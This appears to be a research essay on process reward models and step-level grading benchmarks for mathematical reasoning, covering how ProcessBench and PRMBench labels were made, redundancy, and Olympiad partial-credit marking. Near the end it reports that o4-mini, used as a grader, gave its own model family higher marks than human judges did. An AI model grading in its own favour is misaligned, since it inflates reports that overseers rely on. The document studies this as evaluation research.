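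*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes PRMs from value models. A PRM should judge whether the current step is correct, whereas a value model predicts whether the solution will eventually succeed. Training a PRM on labels from continuations turns it into something close to a value model. Zhang and colleagues also had a language model judge the steps of the same 860,000 solutions directly, and the two methods agreed on where the error was in only about 40% of them.

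A high score for a step can therefore mean that the step is valid or that a model is likely to reach the correct answer from it. That likelihood is also a matter of fact rather than preference, since raters can be wrong about how often a model will succeed from a given point. But it depends on both the step and the model, so the same step can get a higher label when a stronger model completes the solution.

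### How ProcessBench got its labels

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models can find mistakes in mathematical solutions that experts have already checked. It contains 3,400 solutions: 400 to grade-school problems from GSM8K and 1,000 each to problems from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The last two contain problems from mathematical Olympiads. Twelve open models wrote the solutions, and one of these models, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, also divided all the solutions into steps of similar size. The model being tested must name the earliest step that contains an error, or conclude that there is none.

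Zheng and colleagues list four kinds of error:

- Mathematical errors, such as a wrong calculation or formula.
- Logical errors, such as an invalid deduction or an unwarranted assumption.
- Conceptual errors, where the solution misunderstands or misapplies a concept.
- Completeness errors, where the solution leaves out a condition, constraint or justification and the omission affects its validity.

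The list is not exhaustive, and annotators could also rely on their own expertise. They didn't have to record which kind of error they found, so nobody can count how many labels are based on a missing justification.

The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and had passed an exam for the job, but they still hesitated when they weren't sure how to solve a problem. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave them reference solutions, which the PRM800K labellers did not have. Three annotators judged each solution. If they disagreed, the researchers added a fourth and, if necessary, a fifth, until three had given the same verdict. If no three of the five agreed, the researchers dropped the solution. In all, they discarded about 30% of the solutions.

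They also discarded the rare solutions (under 1%) in which the experts found no error but the final answer differed from the reference. The experts may have missed an error, but reference answers can also be wrong. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) reviewed 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, and found that 16 had wrong or unphysical reference answers.

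Access to the reference may also have influenced the experts. Yeadon and colleagues had eight language models look for errors in physics solutions, with and without the right answer. Having the right answer helped the models flag solutions with wrong final answers, but there was no sign that it helped them flag flawed solutions with right final answers. When the researchers presented a solution's own wrong answer as the certified one, seven of the models flagged such solutions 66 percentage points less often. People may be less suggestible than these models. Zheng and colleagues told their annotators to check every step even though they had the reference, but they report no comparison with annotators who lacked it.

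### A worked example

One problem in ProcessBench asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The solution proceeds as follows:

1. The cosine repeats every 360°.
2. Since 568 − 360 = 208, cos 568° = cos 208°.
3. The cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ). Therefore cos 208° = cos(−28°).
4. The cosine of an angle equals the cosine of its negative, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.

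This leads to n = 28, which is wrong. The annotators put the earliest error in the third step. The correct identity is cos(180° − θ) = −cos θ. The solution's version fails at θ = 30°, for example, because cos 30° is about 0.87 and cos 150° is about −0.87. A valid third step would have used cos θ = cos(360° − θ), which gives n = 360 − 208 = 152.

The fourth step is harder to classify because its equation is true, but by then the solution uses the wrong angle. Zheng and colleagues call the correctness of such steps ambiguous or debatable, so they ask only for the first error.

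A label based on continuations could differ here. A model continuing from the third step might compute that cos 28° is positive and cos 568° is negative, then go back and reach the correct answer, 152. If six out of eight attempts did so, the false identity would get a soft label of 0.75.

### Where the experts agreed

Zheng and colleagues chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. Many of the solutions with right answers contained an error.

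| Source of problems | Right answers with a flawed step | First three annotators agreed, flawed solutions | First three annotators agreed, fully correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3.5% | 66.7% | 95.9% |
| MATH | 18.8% | 59.4% | 91.9% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% | 52.8% | 85.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 51.8% | 47.8% | 80.1% |

On Omni-MATH, 259 of the 500 solutions with a correct answer contained a mistake, so a verifier that checks only the final answer would have accepted more flawed solutions than sound ones. The labels show where an error occurs but not how much it matters, and some of the mistakes may be slips that don't affect the answer, like those in the taxonomy of Mang and colleagues.

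The agreement figures are better than they look, because all three annotators had to name the same step in a flawed solution. Flawed Omni-MATH solutions have 8.6 steps on average, so three people choosing at random among the steps and "no error" would all agree only about 1% of the time. The experts agreed 47.8% of the time. We would expect this if they were detecting something in the solutions, so it favors the view that reward scores measure quality.

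Much of the disagreement may be about where an error is rather than whether there is one. In a pilot study by Yeadon and colleagues, six annotators judged 18 physics solutions. Pairs agreed 86% of the time on whether a solution contained an error, but only 43% on the exact step, or 64% if neighbouring steps counted as a match.

Still, the table covers only the solutions that were kept. The first three annotators agreed on about 66% of these 3,400 solutions. They can have agreed on almost none of the discarded ones, so the figure is roughly 46% when those are included. Some of the kept labels are also narrow majorities. For 26.6% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions, it took five annotators to find three who agreed, so two of the five gave a different verdict.

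### PRMs compared with critic models

ProcessBench reports an F1 score, 2ab / (a + b), where a is a model's accuracy on flawed solutions and b is its accuracy on correct ones. A model that finds where 60% of the flawed solutions go wrong and accepts 90% of the correct ones gets 2 × 60 × 90 / 150 = 72, compared with an ordinary average of 75. A model that accepts every solution gets 0, compared with an ordinary average of 50. The overall score is the average of the F1 scores for the four sources of problems.

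Zheng and colleagues tested PRMs alongside critic models, which are general language models prompted to find the errors in a solution. In December 2024, the critic models performed much better than the PRMs.

| Model | Type | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | PRM, labels from continuations | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | PRM | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | PRM, labels from people | 56.5 |
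| GPT-4o | Critic model | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Critic model | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | Critic model | 87.9 |

A critic model can reason at length before it gives a verdict, while these PRMs must score each step immediately. On the cosine problem, QwQ-32B-Preview first expressed uncertainty about the false identity, then tested it with 30° and found that it failed. *Socratic-PRMBench* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to plant errors in correct solutions and compared how PRMs and critic models did on them. The best critic model beat the best PRM on all ten kinds of error in restating a problem, breaking it down, gathering information or checking the work, though on one kind the margin was only 0.4 points.

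The best critic models usually picked the same step as the ProcessBench annotators, though no one had trained them to imitate those annotators. This is some evidence that reward scores measure quality. But the models learned from a great deal of mathematics written by people, so they may have learned the experts' conventions too.

The source of a PRM's labels made a large difference too. Zhang and colleagues trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on three sets of labels and tested each version in two ways. One was a best-of-8 test, in which the PRM chose one of eight solutions and was scored only on whether the final answer was correct.

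| Source of labels | Solutions | Right answers in best-of-8 | ProcessBench F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Another language model's judgement | 860,000 | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The PRMs rank in opposite orders on the two tests. The best-of-8 differences are too small to support much of a conclusion, and taking the most common of the eight answers scored 66.2%, higher than any of the PRMs. On ProcessBench, training on human labels gave clearly better results despite the much smaller dataset. A developer who looked only at final answers would have had no reason to pay for human labels.

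Continuation labels are weak mainly on hard problems. On GSM8K they did better than human labels (74.0 compared with 68.2). But on Omni-MATH, the PRM trained on continuation labels found the first error in only 12.1% of flawed solutions and accepted only 54.4% of correct ones, compared with 29.8% and 86.3% for the PRM trained on PRM800K. When a problem is too hard for the model that writes the continuations, even good steps get a label of 0, which would explain why the PRM trained on those labels rejected so many correct solutions.

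### Why scores have stopped rising

PRMs soon improved. Zhang and colleagues released a 72-billion-parameter PRM trained on solutions where the continuations and a language model's judgement agreed. It scored 78.3 on ProcessBench. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the best result for a PRM at the time.

The most recent scores, from *LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), are 84.9 for Claude Sonnet 5, 84.7 for Claude Fable 5.1, 84.5 for Claude Opus 5 and 79.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol. All four are below the 87.9 that o1-mini scored almost two years earlier, although the newer models are far better at mathematics.

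Zheng and colleagues asked o1-mini only for the first faulty step, while Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues asked for a label on every step and counted unreadable responses as wrong. But if some labels are mistaken or could reasonably have been different, that would also keep scores from rising, because even a perfect mathematician would score below 100.

A result from Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues makes this explanation more plausible. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to judge steps by the PRM800K labels, and it scored 83.0 on ProcessBench, above GPT-5.6 Sol. On Hard2Verify, which has harder problems and different marking rules, the same model scored 63.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.5. The small model's lead on ProcessBench more likely comes from learning what annotators of this kind count as an error, or from training on similar solutions, than from being better at mathematics.

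Zheng and colleagues warn that some of their labels may be wrong, particularly on Olympiad-level problems. No one appears to have published an independent audit of the labels, so it is unclear how much of the 12 to 15 point shortfall comes from model errors rather than wrong labels.

### How much justification a step needs

Annotators can settle a dispute about the cosine identity by plugging in an angle, but they have no such test for a true step given without a reason. Researchers have adopted different rules for judging these steps.

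| Labels | A true step that lacks a justification | Steps after the first error |
|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | Negative if its computations are hard to verify | No label |
| ProcessBench | An error only if the gap affects the solution's validity | No label |
| Hard2Verify | Wrong if it has too little support | Wrong if they build on the error |
| LeanPRM | Wrong | All wrong |
| Physics solutions of Yeadon and colleagues | Not an error in itself | No label |

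Each rule suits some purpose. Pandit and colleagues modelled theirs on competitions, where a solution gets full marks only if the whole argument is sound. Yeadon and colleagues wanted to find false statements, and an omitted proof is not one. But the same solution can count as free of errors under one rule and as wrong from its third step under another.

The choice of rule may affect scores considerably. To make their own labels, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had a Claude model write each step of a proof both in words and in Lean, a language that lets a program check proofs. They defined the first error as the first step that failed the check for what a second model judged to be a mathematical reason. A small model trained on these labels scored higher than the one trained on PRM800K on four benchmarks, but lower on ProcessBench (74.9 against 83.0). They suspect that most of this gap comes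 from the stricter rule. In a longer training run, the model increasingly flagged a step before the one that the ProcessBench annotators had marked, 158 times at first, then 236, then 379. They have not checked whether those early flags were reasonable.

One of the examples in ProcessBench shows how debatable such an objection can be. The problem is to prove that among any 1,985 different whole numbers with no prime factor above 25, there are four whose product is a perfect fourth power. There are nine primes up to 25, so each number has nine exponents, each even or odd, which allows 2^9 = 512 patterns. Two numbers with the same pattern multiply to a square. The fifth step of the proof is the claim that n such numbers contain at least (n − 512)/2 separate pairs with matching patterns. The reason given is that as long as more than 512 numbers are left, two must share a pattern, so one can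 set that pair aside and repeat the argument on the other n − 2.

The label for this step is "unjustified assumption", and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues hold that the text does not justify the count. The count is correct, though, because the other n − 2 numbers yield at least (n − 2 − 512)/2 pairs, and the pair set aside brings the total to (n − 512)/2. Many mathematicians would probably accept the step as written. Claude Sonnet 5 and Fable 5.1 accepted the entire proof. Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol first objected to the sixth step, which counts the square roots of the pairs' products without allowing for two pairs having the same one. All four models were wrong by the benchmark's labels.

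Hard2Verify contains 200 solutions that leading 2025 models wrote for recent Olympiad-level problems, with 1,860 labelled steps. At finding the first error, the 72-billion-parameter PRM scored 37.3, down from 78.3 on ProcessBench, while GPT-5, used as a critic model, scored 69.7. Pandit and colleagues found that weak verifiers marked nearly every step as correct. The stricter rule may explain part of the fall, but the scores can't show how much, because the problems were also harder and the solutions came from stronger models, whose mistakes were probably subtler.

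The solutions that Zheng and colleagues discarded, which they suggest may have been too hard for the annotators, would be the best place to study such disputes. If they were too hard, there was a fact about where the error lay and the experts failed to find it, which is consistent with the quality reading. But some experts may have understood a solution equally well and disagreed about how much it had to explain. Each expert's verdict and reasons would help to show which of these happened.

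Yeadon and colleagues discussed their annotators' disagreements, the largest source of which was how to treat exploratory reasoning, where a solution tries an approach and then drops it. They decided not to count an abandoned attempt as an error, but to count any false claim made during it. The annotators were physicists judging physics, but they still needed this rule because they disagreed about what a written solution should be allowed to contain.

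## PRMBench: marking down steps that are correct but redundant

A solution can be free of errors and still contain unnecessary steps. ProcessBench has no category for these, but *PRMBENCH* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025) counts them as faults, even though it says that redundant steps "do not affect correctness". So even in mathematics, where a program or an expert can establish what is correct, this benchmark ranks PRMs on more than how well they judge correctness.

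### Nine kinds of fault

PRMBench has 6,216 problems with solutions and 83,456 labelled steps. The model being tested judges every step, not just the first faulty one. The problems fall into three groups: simplicity (steps the solution doesn't need), soundness (false steps), and sensitivity (overlooked conditions and traps).

| Group | Category | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Simplicity | Redundancy | Repeating a calculation that is already finished |
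| Simplicity | Circular logic | Assuming the answer, then confirming it |
| Soundness | Contradicting known facts ("empirical soundness") | Adding a fee that the problem doesn't mention |
| Soundness | Contradicting another step | Using x² = x − 1 after x² = x + 1 |
| Soundness | Borrowing a rule from where it doesn't belong | Replacing x³ with the cube root of x |
| Soundness | Stating a falsehood with great confidence | "Correcting" 1,250 to 12,500 |
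| Sensitivity | Missing a condition | Treating (√(x − 3))² = 5 as \|x − 3\| = 5, which adds the false solution x = −2 |
| Sensitivity | Falling for a trap | Applying a theorem about functions that output a single number to one that outputs a vector |
| Sensitivity | None: a second correct solution to the same problem | Setting up the same equations in cents instead of dollars |

In one problem, a scoop of gelato costs 1,200 lire in Italy and $1.50 in the United States, and the task is to find what a million lire are worth in dollars. The original solution divides 1.50 by 1,200 to get 0.00125, then multiplies by a million to get $1,250. In the redundant version, one extra step repeats the division and another repeats the multiplication. In the unsound version, an extra step adds a 10% transaction fee, which makes the answer $1,375.

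The circular example asks for the value of x³ − 2x + 1 when x² − x − 1 = 0. The solution assumes that the value is 2, substitutes x + 1 for x², and declares the assumption confirmed. The same lines in reverse order would be a proof, because the substitution turns the assumed equation into x² − x + 1 = 2, which is the given equation rearranged. Song and colleagues define circular logic as a form of redundancy in which the reasoning loops back to an earlier step. *R-PRM* (2025), which describes a PRM tested on the benchmark, defines it as reintroducing conclusions as premises. Looping back only wastes words, whereas an argument that assumes its conclusion proves nothing. Redundancy is therefore the cleaner test of whether PRMBench goes beyond correctness.

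Socratic-PRMBench also treats redundancy as an error. Li and colleagues planted 20 types of error in it, and four are kinds of redundancy, such as collecting information that the problem doesn't require.

### How GPT-4o planted the faults

Song and colleagues started from PRM800K solutions in which every step was correct. They gave GPT-4o a definition of one type of fault and asked it to introduce that fault into each solution and list the steps that were now faulty. The only exception was the category without faults, for which another model, QwQ, wrote the additional correct solutions.

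Five volunteers with a bachelor's degree or the equivalent then checked 10% of the items. They judged over 92% of the alterations correct and reasonable, and over 98% of them different from the original. If that sample is typical, up to about 500 items contain a poor alteration. For redundancy, the volunteers checked whether an alteration fitted the definition they had been given, not whether a redundant step makes a solution worse.

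### What a score near 50 means

The paper's formula is

PRMScore = w₁ · F1_neg + w₂ · F1.

F1_neg measures how well a model finds faulty steps. It equals 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of flagged steps that are faulty and R is the share of faulty steps that the model flags. F1 is the same measure for correct steps. (ProcessBench uses the name F1 for a different average, of accuracy on flawed and on correct solutions.) Song and colleagues say they designed the weights to separate the models as much as possible, but their published figures fit weights of one half each. *MedPRMBench* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to medical reasoning, gives the formula with those weights.

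In the redundancy category, solutions average 15.3 steps, of which 2.0 (about 13%) are redundant. The first three rows below are calculated from that share, and the others come from the paper.

| Judge | F1, correct steps | F1, redundant steps | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every step | 93.0 | 0 | 46.5 |
| Tosses a coin for each step | 63.5 | 20.6 | 42.1 |
| Flags 13% of steps at random | 87.0 | 13.0 | 50.0 |
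| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 91.9 | 8.8 | 50.4 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 91.5 | 30.5 | 61.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 91.4 | 45.6 | 68.5 |

The 50 in the third row is the highest score that random guessing can achieve on average. Suppose a share p of the steps is faulty and a judge flags a share q at random. Then F1_neg is 2pq / (p + q) and F1 is 2(1 − p)(1 − q) / (2 − p − q). When q = p, these equal p and 1 − p, so their average is one half whatever p is, and any other q gives less. A model that scores near 50 may be guessing, or it may be accepting nearly every step.

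Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B flagged 5.4% of the redundant steps and 2.6% of the others, so it responded slightly to redundancy but accepted almost all of the redundant steps.

### Results in 2025 and since

| Judge | Overall | Redundancy | Circular logic | Empirical soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 83.8 | 80.2 | 81.7 | 84.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 68.8 | 68.5 | 63.8 | 72.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 68.2 | 50.4 | 58.8 | 73.7 |
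| ReasonEval-7B | 60.1 | 61.0 | 50.1 | 62.1 |
| Math-Shepherd | 47.0 | 44.0 | 50.3 | 49.4 |

The best overall model score in the paper was 68.8, 15 points below the human score. OpenAI's o1-mini also scored 68.8, but on a sample of only 394 items. The human scores are less reliable than they look, because three volunteers divided the nine categories among themselves and judged 50 items from each. The human score of 80.2 for redundancy therefore seems to rest on one person's judgments of 50 solutions.

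Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B's developers wanted a model that classifies steps as correct or incorrect, and a repeated division is correct. PRMBench marks the model wrong for classifying it that way, so it would be odd to call the score of 50.4 a failure of mathematical judgement.

PRMs have since improved on both counts. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest scores, with a 14-billion-parameter model that reached 74.6 overall, 80.3 on empirical soundness and 69.5 on redundancy. The model reads the rest of the solution before it judges a step, on the grounds that some steps prove useful only in hindsight. That should help with redundancy, because whether a solution needs a step depends on what comes after it. But the model was also trained on solutions with planted errors and on examples from PRM800K, the source of PRMBench's solutions, and either could have raised its scores.

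Ordinary retraining has helped less. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM's score from 65.5 to 67.2 overall and from 49.1 to 51.4 on redundancy. *Neuro-symbolic PRM* (2026) adds a program that checks whether steps are valid, and attributes gains in soundness and sensitivity to it. The program can't be expected to catch redundant steps, because they are valid.

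General language models are also less accurate on redundancy. In *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested four small or inexpensive models on 200 items from each group and measured the share of steps the models judged correctly.

| Model | Simplicity | Soundness |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 67% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77% | 84% |
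| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 71% | 84% |

Larger models may do better. Giving these four models the right answer to the problem made no consistent difference. That is unsurprising for redundancy, because you can't tell from the answer which steps could be deleted. In medicine, GPT-5.4 led with 75.4 overall. Solutions with redundant steps were again the hardest for leading models, which averaged 64.5 on them.

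### Why ReasonEval did better on redundancy

ReasonEval-7B was well behind the Qwen PRM overall but beat it by more than ten points on redundancy. The likely reason is that it has a separate score for it. Xia, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy*, trained ReasonEval on all three PRM800K labels, so that for each step it gives a probability of positive (correct and useful), neutral (correct but no progress) and negative (wrong). They then define two scores:

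- validity = P(positive) + P(neutral)
- redundancy = P(neutral)

If ReasonEval's probabilities for a step are 0.30, 0.65 and 0.05, the step has a validity of 0.95 and a redundancy of 0.65. A PRM with a single score for correctness would report only something like the 0.95. PRMBench's procedure includes both a validity and a redundancy score, so ReasonEval could use its redundancy score.

Results outside mathematics support this explanation. Song and colleagues built similar tests in biology, chemistry and physics, where ReasonEval-7B scored 74.5, 69.4 and 71.5 on redundancy and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 42.8, 44.8 and 44.2. But a separate score alone isn't enough. On the mathematics items, ReasonEval-34B and ReasonEval-7B both caught a quarter of the redundant steps, but the 34B model wrongly flagged 14.7% of the other steps, compared with 6.0% for the 7B model, and scored only 54.8.

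The PRM800K labellers used the neutral label for acceptable steps, whereas in ReasonEval, Xia and colleagues treat it as a sign of inefficiency. Song and colleagues suggest training PRMs on fewer neutral steps so that they score redundant steps lower.

Xia and colleagues found that versions of ReasonEval built on models that were better at mathematics were generally better at detecting invalid steps, but they found no such relationship for redundant steps. They suspect that the developers of the underlying models cared more about correct solutions than efficient ones, and they also mention the "inherent ambiguity" of redundancy. If redundancy is partly a convention, one would expect this pattern, because skill in mathematics doesn't help a model identify which steps someone else would call redundant.

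### Brevity as a measurable benefit

Song and colleagues prefer short solutions because redundant steps take computing time and removing them makes the core of a problem easier to understand. The first effect can be measured. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026) cuts steps from the end of a model's reasoning and forces it to answer. It defines the redundancy of a correct solution as the largest share of steps that can be cut this way while the model still answers correctly. The figure was above 60% for all four models on both sets of problems.

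Excess length can also stop a model from giving a right answer. *APR* (2026) examined responses that hit a length limit before giving a final answer, and in 23.2% of them the right answer had already appeared in the reasoning. Xia and colleagues removed solutions with high redundancy scores from a set of training data, leaving 71.9% of it. The resulting model solved 21.8% of MATH problems, compared with 20.3% for a model trained on a random selection of the same size and 22.2% for one trained on the full set.

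All this supports the view that reward scores measure quality. A rater who takes length as a sign of thoroughness can be wrong about how many resources a solution uses, or about whether a model trained on it will do better. Economy would then be a second feature that makes a solution good, and as much a matter of fact as correctness.

The difficulty is that PRMBench's labels don't measure any of these benefits. A superfluous remark of five words gets the same label as a superfluous page. Nor do the labels reliably pick out what a solution could do without, as the example that Song and colleagues gave GPT-4o to imitate shows. It is another solution to the problem about x³ − 2x + 1:

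1. It solves x² − x − 1 = 0 with the quadratic formula and gets x = (1 ± √5)/2.
2. It replaces x² with x + 1, simplifies, and reaches the answer, 2.
3. The altered version adds a step before the last substitution, which solves the equation again to verify that x² = x + 1.

PRMBench labels only the step GPT-4o inserted as redundant. But the solution never uses the two roots from the quadratic formula, so the part that computes them could also be deleted without affecting the answer, which makes it redundant by the paper's own definition. Nobody seems to have counted how many of the original solutions contain unnecessary steps like these, but if many do, a PRM that flags them loses points for correct judgments.

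Another problem is that a model trained to avoid steps that look redundant might stop making the checks that would have caught its mistakes. Suppose a model makes a slip in 5 of 100 solutions, and checking the calculation catches 4 of the 5. Checking raises the number of correct solutions from 95 to 99, although it changes nothing in the other 96. PRMBench starts only from correct solutions, so every check that GPT-4o adds is bound to look redundant.

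### Redundant for whom

A mathematician doesn't need the added step in that example, which confirms that x² = x + 1, but a pupil who has just started learning about equations might. The original solution says only that "since" x² − x − 1 = 0, one can replace x² with x + 1, and the pupil may not see why until someone moves the other two terms to the right-hand side.

ReasonEval has a similar weakness. It gave high redundancy scores to a family of models called Abel because their solutions often begin by restating the problem, which it treats as useless. George Pólya's *How to Solve It* (1945), a classic guide for students and teachers, recommends restating a problem and checking the result. Xia and colleagues warn that redundant steps could mislead pupils. That may well be true of some steps, but they didn't test this with pupils.

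"Redundant" is relative, like "small" in Geach's example, because a step is redundant for a reader who can manage without it. Once the reader is fixed, whether a step is redundant is a question of fact, which one could test by removing the step and seeing whether such readers still follow the argument. *How Much Thinking is Enough?* does something like this with a language model in place of the reader. So PRMBench's labels do not simply record a taste, but PRMBench does not specify the reader, and GPT-4o and the volunteers had to assume one.

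Even when the reader is known, someone has to decide how heavily to weigh a superfluous step relative to a false one. PRMBench counts them equally. Suppose a PRM learned to do the same and scored a needless check at 0.10, and a developer multiplied step scores as Lightman and colleagues do. A correct solution with nine steps at 0.97 and one needless check would score 0.08. If the tenth step were instead scored at 0.50, meaning it was as likely to be wrong as right, the solution would score 0.38. The developer would pick the doubtful solution over the correct one, and mathematics gives no basis for putting that much weight on brevity.

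## Olympiad proofs marked out of seven: partial credit

An outcome verifier gives every failed attempt the same score, but examiners routinely rank failed attempts. At the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school pupils, each problem is worth 7 marks, and an incomplete proof can earn some of them. This partial credit provides part of the ranking that a pass/fail verdict lacks. The view that reward scores measure quality extends to failed work if these marks reflect facts about the proofs. But the marks may instead depend on what the examiners have agreed to reward, in which case a reward model trained on them learns that agreement.

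### How the Olympiad settles a mark

The IMO's *General Regulations* (2025) set out the procedure:

1. Before the contest, the chief coordinator directs the writing of a marking scheme for each problem. A jury, made up of the leaders of all the national teams and a chair, approves it.
2. After the contest, each team's leader and deputy mark their own contestants' work by the scheme. Coordinators appointed by the host mark the same work independently.
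3. Two coordinators then meet the team's representatives and try to agree on a whole number from 0 to 7.
4. If they fail, the dispute goes to the problem captain, who is responsible for that problem, and then to the chief coordinator.
5. If the leader and the chief coordinator can't agree either, the jury determines the score. It makes its decisions by majority vote.

A vote settles a proof's score without fixing any gap in the proof. Appeals don't normally change the marking scheme. At the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad (EGMO), for example, the appeal committee must follow the approved scheme, which can change only in special situations.

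The marks for two partial results need not add up to the mark for achieving both. *Guidance for problem captains* (Chen, 2025) advises scheme writers to separate success from failure, and allows for two partial results that earn 2 marks each but 7 together. A 10-mark problem at the 2026 IMC, a contest for university students, divided its marks even less evenly. Given finitely many points in the plane, contestants had to place an infinite chessboard, with squares of side less than 1, so that every point lies inside a white square. The scheme gives 2 marks for solving the case where all the coordinates are rational, and none for merely mentioning Dirichlet's approximation theorem, which the official solution uses.

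If the coordinates are fractions with common denominator q, a board with squares of side 1/(2q) repeats its pattern every 1/q in both directions. All the points then fall at the same place in the pattern, and one can slide the board until that place is the middle of a white square. For other points, Dirichlet's theorem supplies a q for which every coordinate's distance from a multiple of 1/q is small compared with the squares, so the same construction works. Applying the theorem in this way turns a partial solution worth 2 marks into a full one worth 10, while only naming it earns 0.

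### Two incomplete proofs of one problem

In Problem 1 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), contestants must prove that for any k and d, every digit of n^k in base 2n is greater than d once the odd number n is large enough. For n = 11 and k = 3, the base is 22, and 1,331 = 2 · 22² + 16 · 22 + 11, so the digits are 2, 16 and 11.

The USAMO doesn't publish its marking schemes, so Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, wrote their own to mark proofs by language models. In the version below, ⌊x⌋ means x rounded down, and i counts the digits from the right, starting at 0.

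| Step | Marks |
|---|---|
| Write digit i as the remainder of ⌊n^k / (2n)^i⌋ on division by 2n | 1 |
| Rewrite it as ⌊r / (2n)^i⌋, where r is the remainder of n^k on division by (2n)^(i+1) | 3 |
| Show that the digit is at least ⌊n / 2^i⌋ | 2 |
| Choose a large enough bound for n, having shown that n^k has at most k digits | 1 |

The third step works because n^(i+1) divides both n^k and (2n)^(i+1), and therefore divides r. Since n^k is odd and (2n)^(i+1) is even, r can't be 0, so it is at least n^(i+1). So r/(2n)^i is at least n/2^i. Because i is at most k − 1, every digit exceeds d once n is greater than 2^(k−1) · (d + 1).

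Suppose Ana completes the first two steps, writes that r is "clearly large", and declares the theorem proved. Ben solves the problem for k = 1, 2 and 3 but says nothing about larger k. For k = 3, he finds that the digits are j, 2j and n if n = 4j + 1, and j, 6j + 4 and n if n = 4j + 3, so all of them grow with n. The scheme gives Ana 4 marks. It lists no marks for small cases, so a strict marker gives Ben 0, although Petrov and colleagues let their judges award points for work that didn't fit the scheme.

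A different scheme might follow the IMC and reward a solved special case. It might give 2 marks for a full proof up to k = 3, and 1 mark for rewriting the digits without finding a lower bound for any of them. Ben would now lead 2 to 1, though neither proof has changed and neither marker has made a mistake.

Both schemes are defensible. Ana is only a few lines from a full proof, while Ben's calculations grow longer with each k and don't suggest a general method. But Ben has proved part of the theorem, whereas everything Ana has justified also holds for even n, where the theorem is false. When n = 10, for example, the base is 20 and 10² = 5 · 20 + 0, so the last digit is 0. One could reasonably say that the key idea is using the fact that n is odd, which the scheme puts in a 2-mark step that Ana never reached.

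### Why nine tests out of ten can be worth nothing

For code, the obvious counterpart to partial marks is the share of tests that a program passes. Suppose a program crashes on an empty list, and one of its ten tests uses an empty list while the other nine use ordinary lists. A patch that changes nothing passes nine tests and scores 90%. A patch that fixes the crash but returns some results in a different order might fail six of the nine ordinary-list tests and score 40%, although only this patch makes progress on the fault.

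If someone adds 90 more tests with ordinary lists, the patch that does nothing scores 99%. The share of tests passed gives every test the same weight, so how much each kind of behaviour counts depends on how many tests the programmers happened to write for it. The share looks more objective than an examiner's marks because a program computes it, but the writer of a marking scheme at least has to decide which steps matter most.

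### How well people and models apply a scheme

Petrov and colleagues had each of eleven language models attempt all six USAMO problems four times. Their four judges had all been in a national IMO team or reached the final stage of selection for one. Two judges marked each solution independently, and the researchers averaged the marks.

The best model, the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1, averaged 12.6 out of 42, though models have improved enormously since. Seven other models averaged 2.0 or less, and only one of their 168 solutions got full marks. With partial credit, those seven averaged between 0.9 and 2.0, whereas counting only full solutions would have given six of them zero. But the paper's statistical test did not establish an order among the seven, so partial credit added little reliable information.

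The researchers also tried three language models as markers. Each received the marking scheme, a correct solution and an example of a marked solution. These are some of the average totals they gave.

| Solutions by | People | Claude 3.7 | o3-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 12.6 | 15.2 | 18.4 | 12.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.3 | 19.3 | 19.6 | 13.8 |
| o4-mini | 8.0 | 23.3 | 21.3 | 15.9 |
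| QwQ | 1.2 | 18.8 | 23.8 | 7.1 |
| o1-pro | 1.2 | 21.0 | 19.3 | 12.8 |

o3-mini put QwQ first of all eleven models. It and Claude 3.7 often gave marks for steps that the solutions had not justified. o4-mini came closer to the human marks but favored its own family: on average, it gave OpenAI's models 8.5 marks more than people had, and the other models 2.8 more.

These are errors rather than differences in taste, because everyone used the same marking scheme and whether a solution has proved that n^k has at most k digits is a matter of fact.

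Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, studied automatic marking on a larger scale. They introduced IMO-Bench, which includes a set of 1,000 proofs with marks from human experts. A model sees only the problem and the proof, with no scheme or reference solution, and chooses one of four verdicts:

- Correct (7 marks): rigorous and complete.
- Almost (6 marks): nearly correct, with minor errors.
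- Partial (1 mark): mostly incorrect, with some relevant results.
- Incorrect (0 marks).

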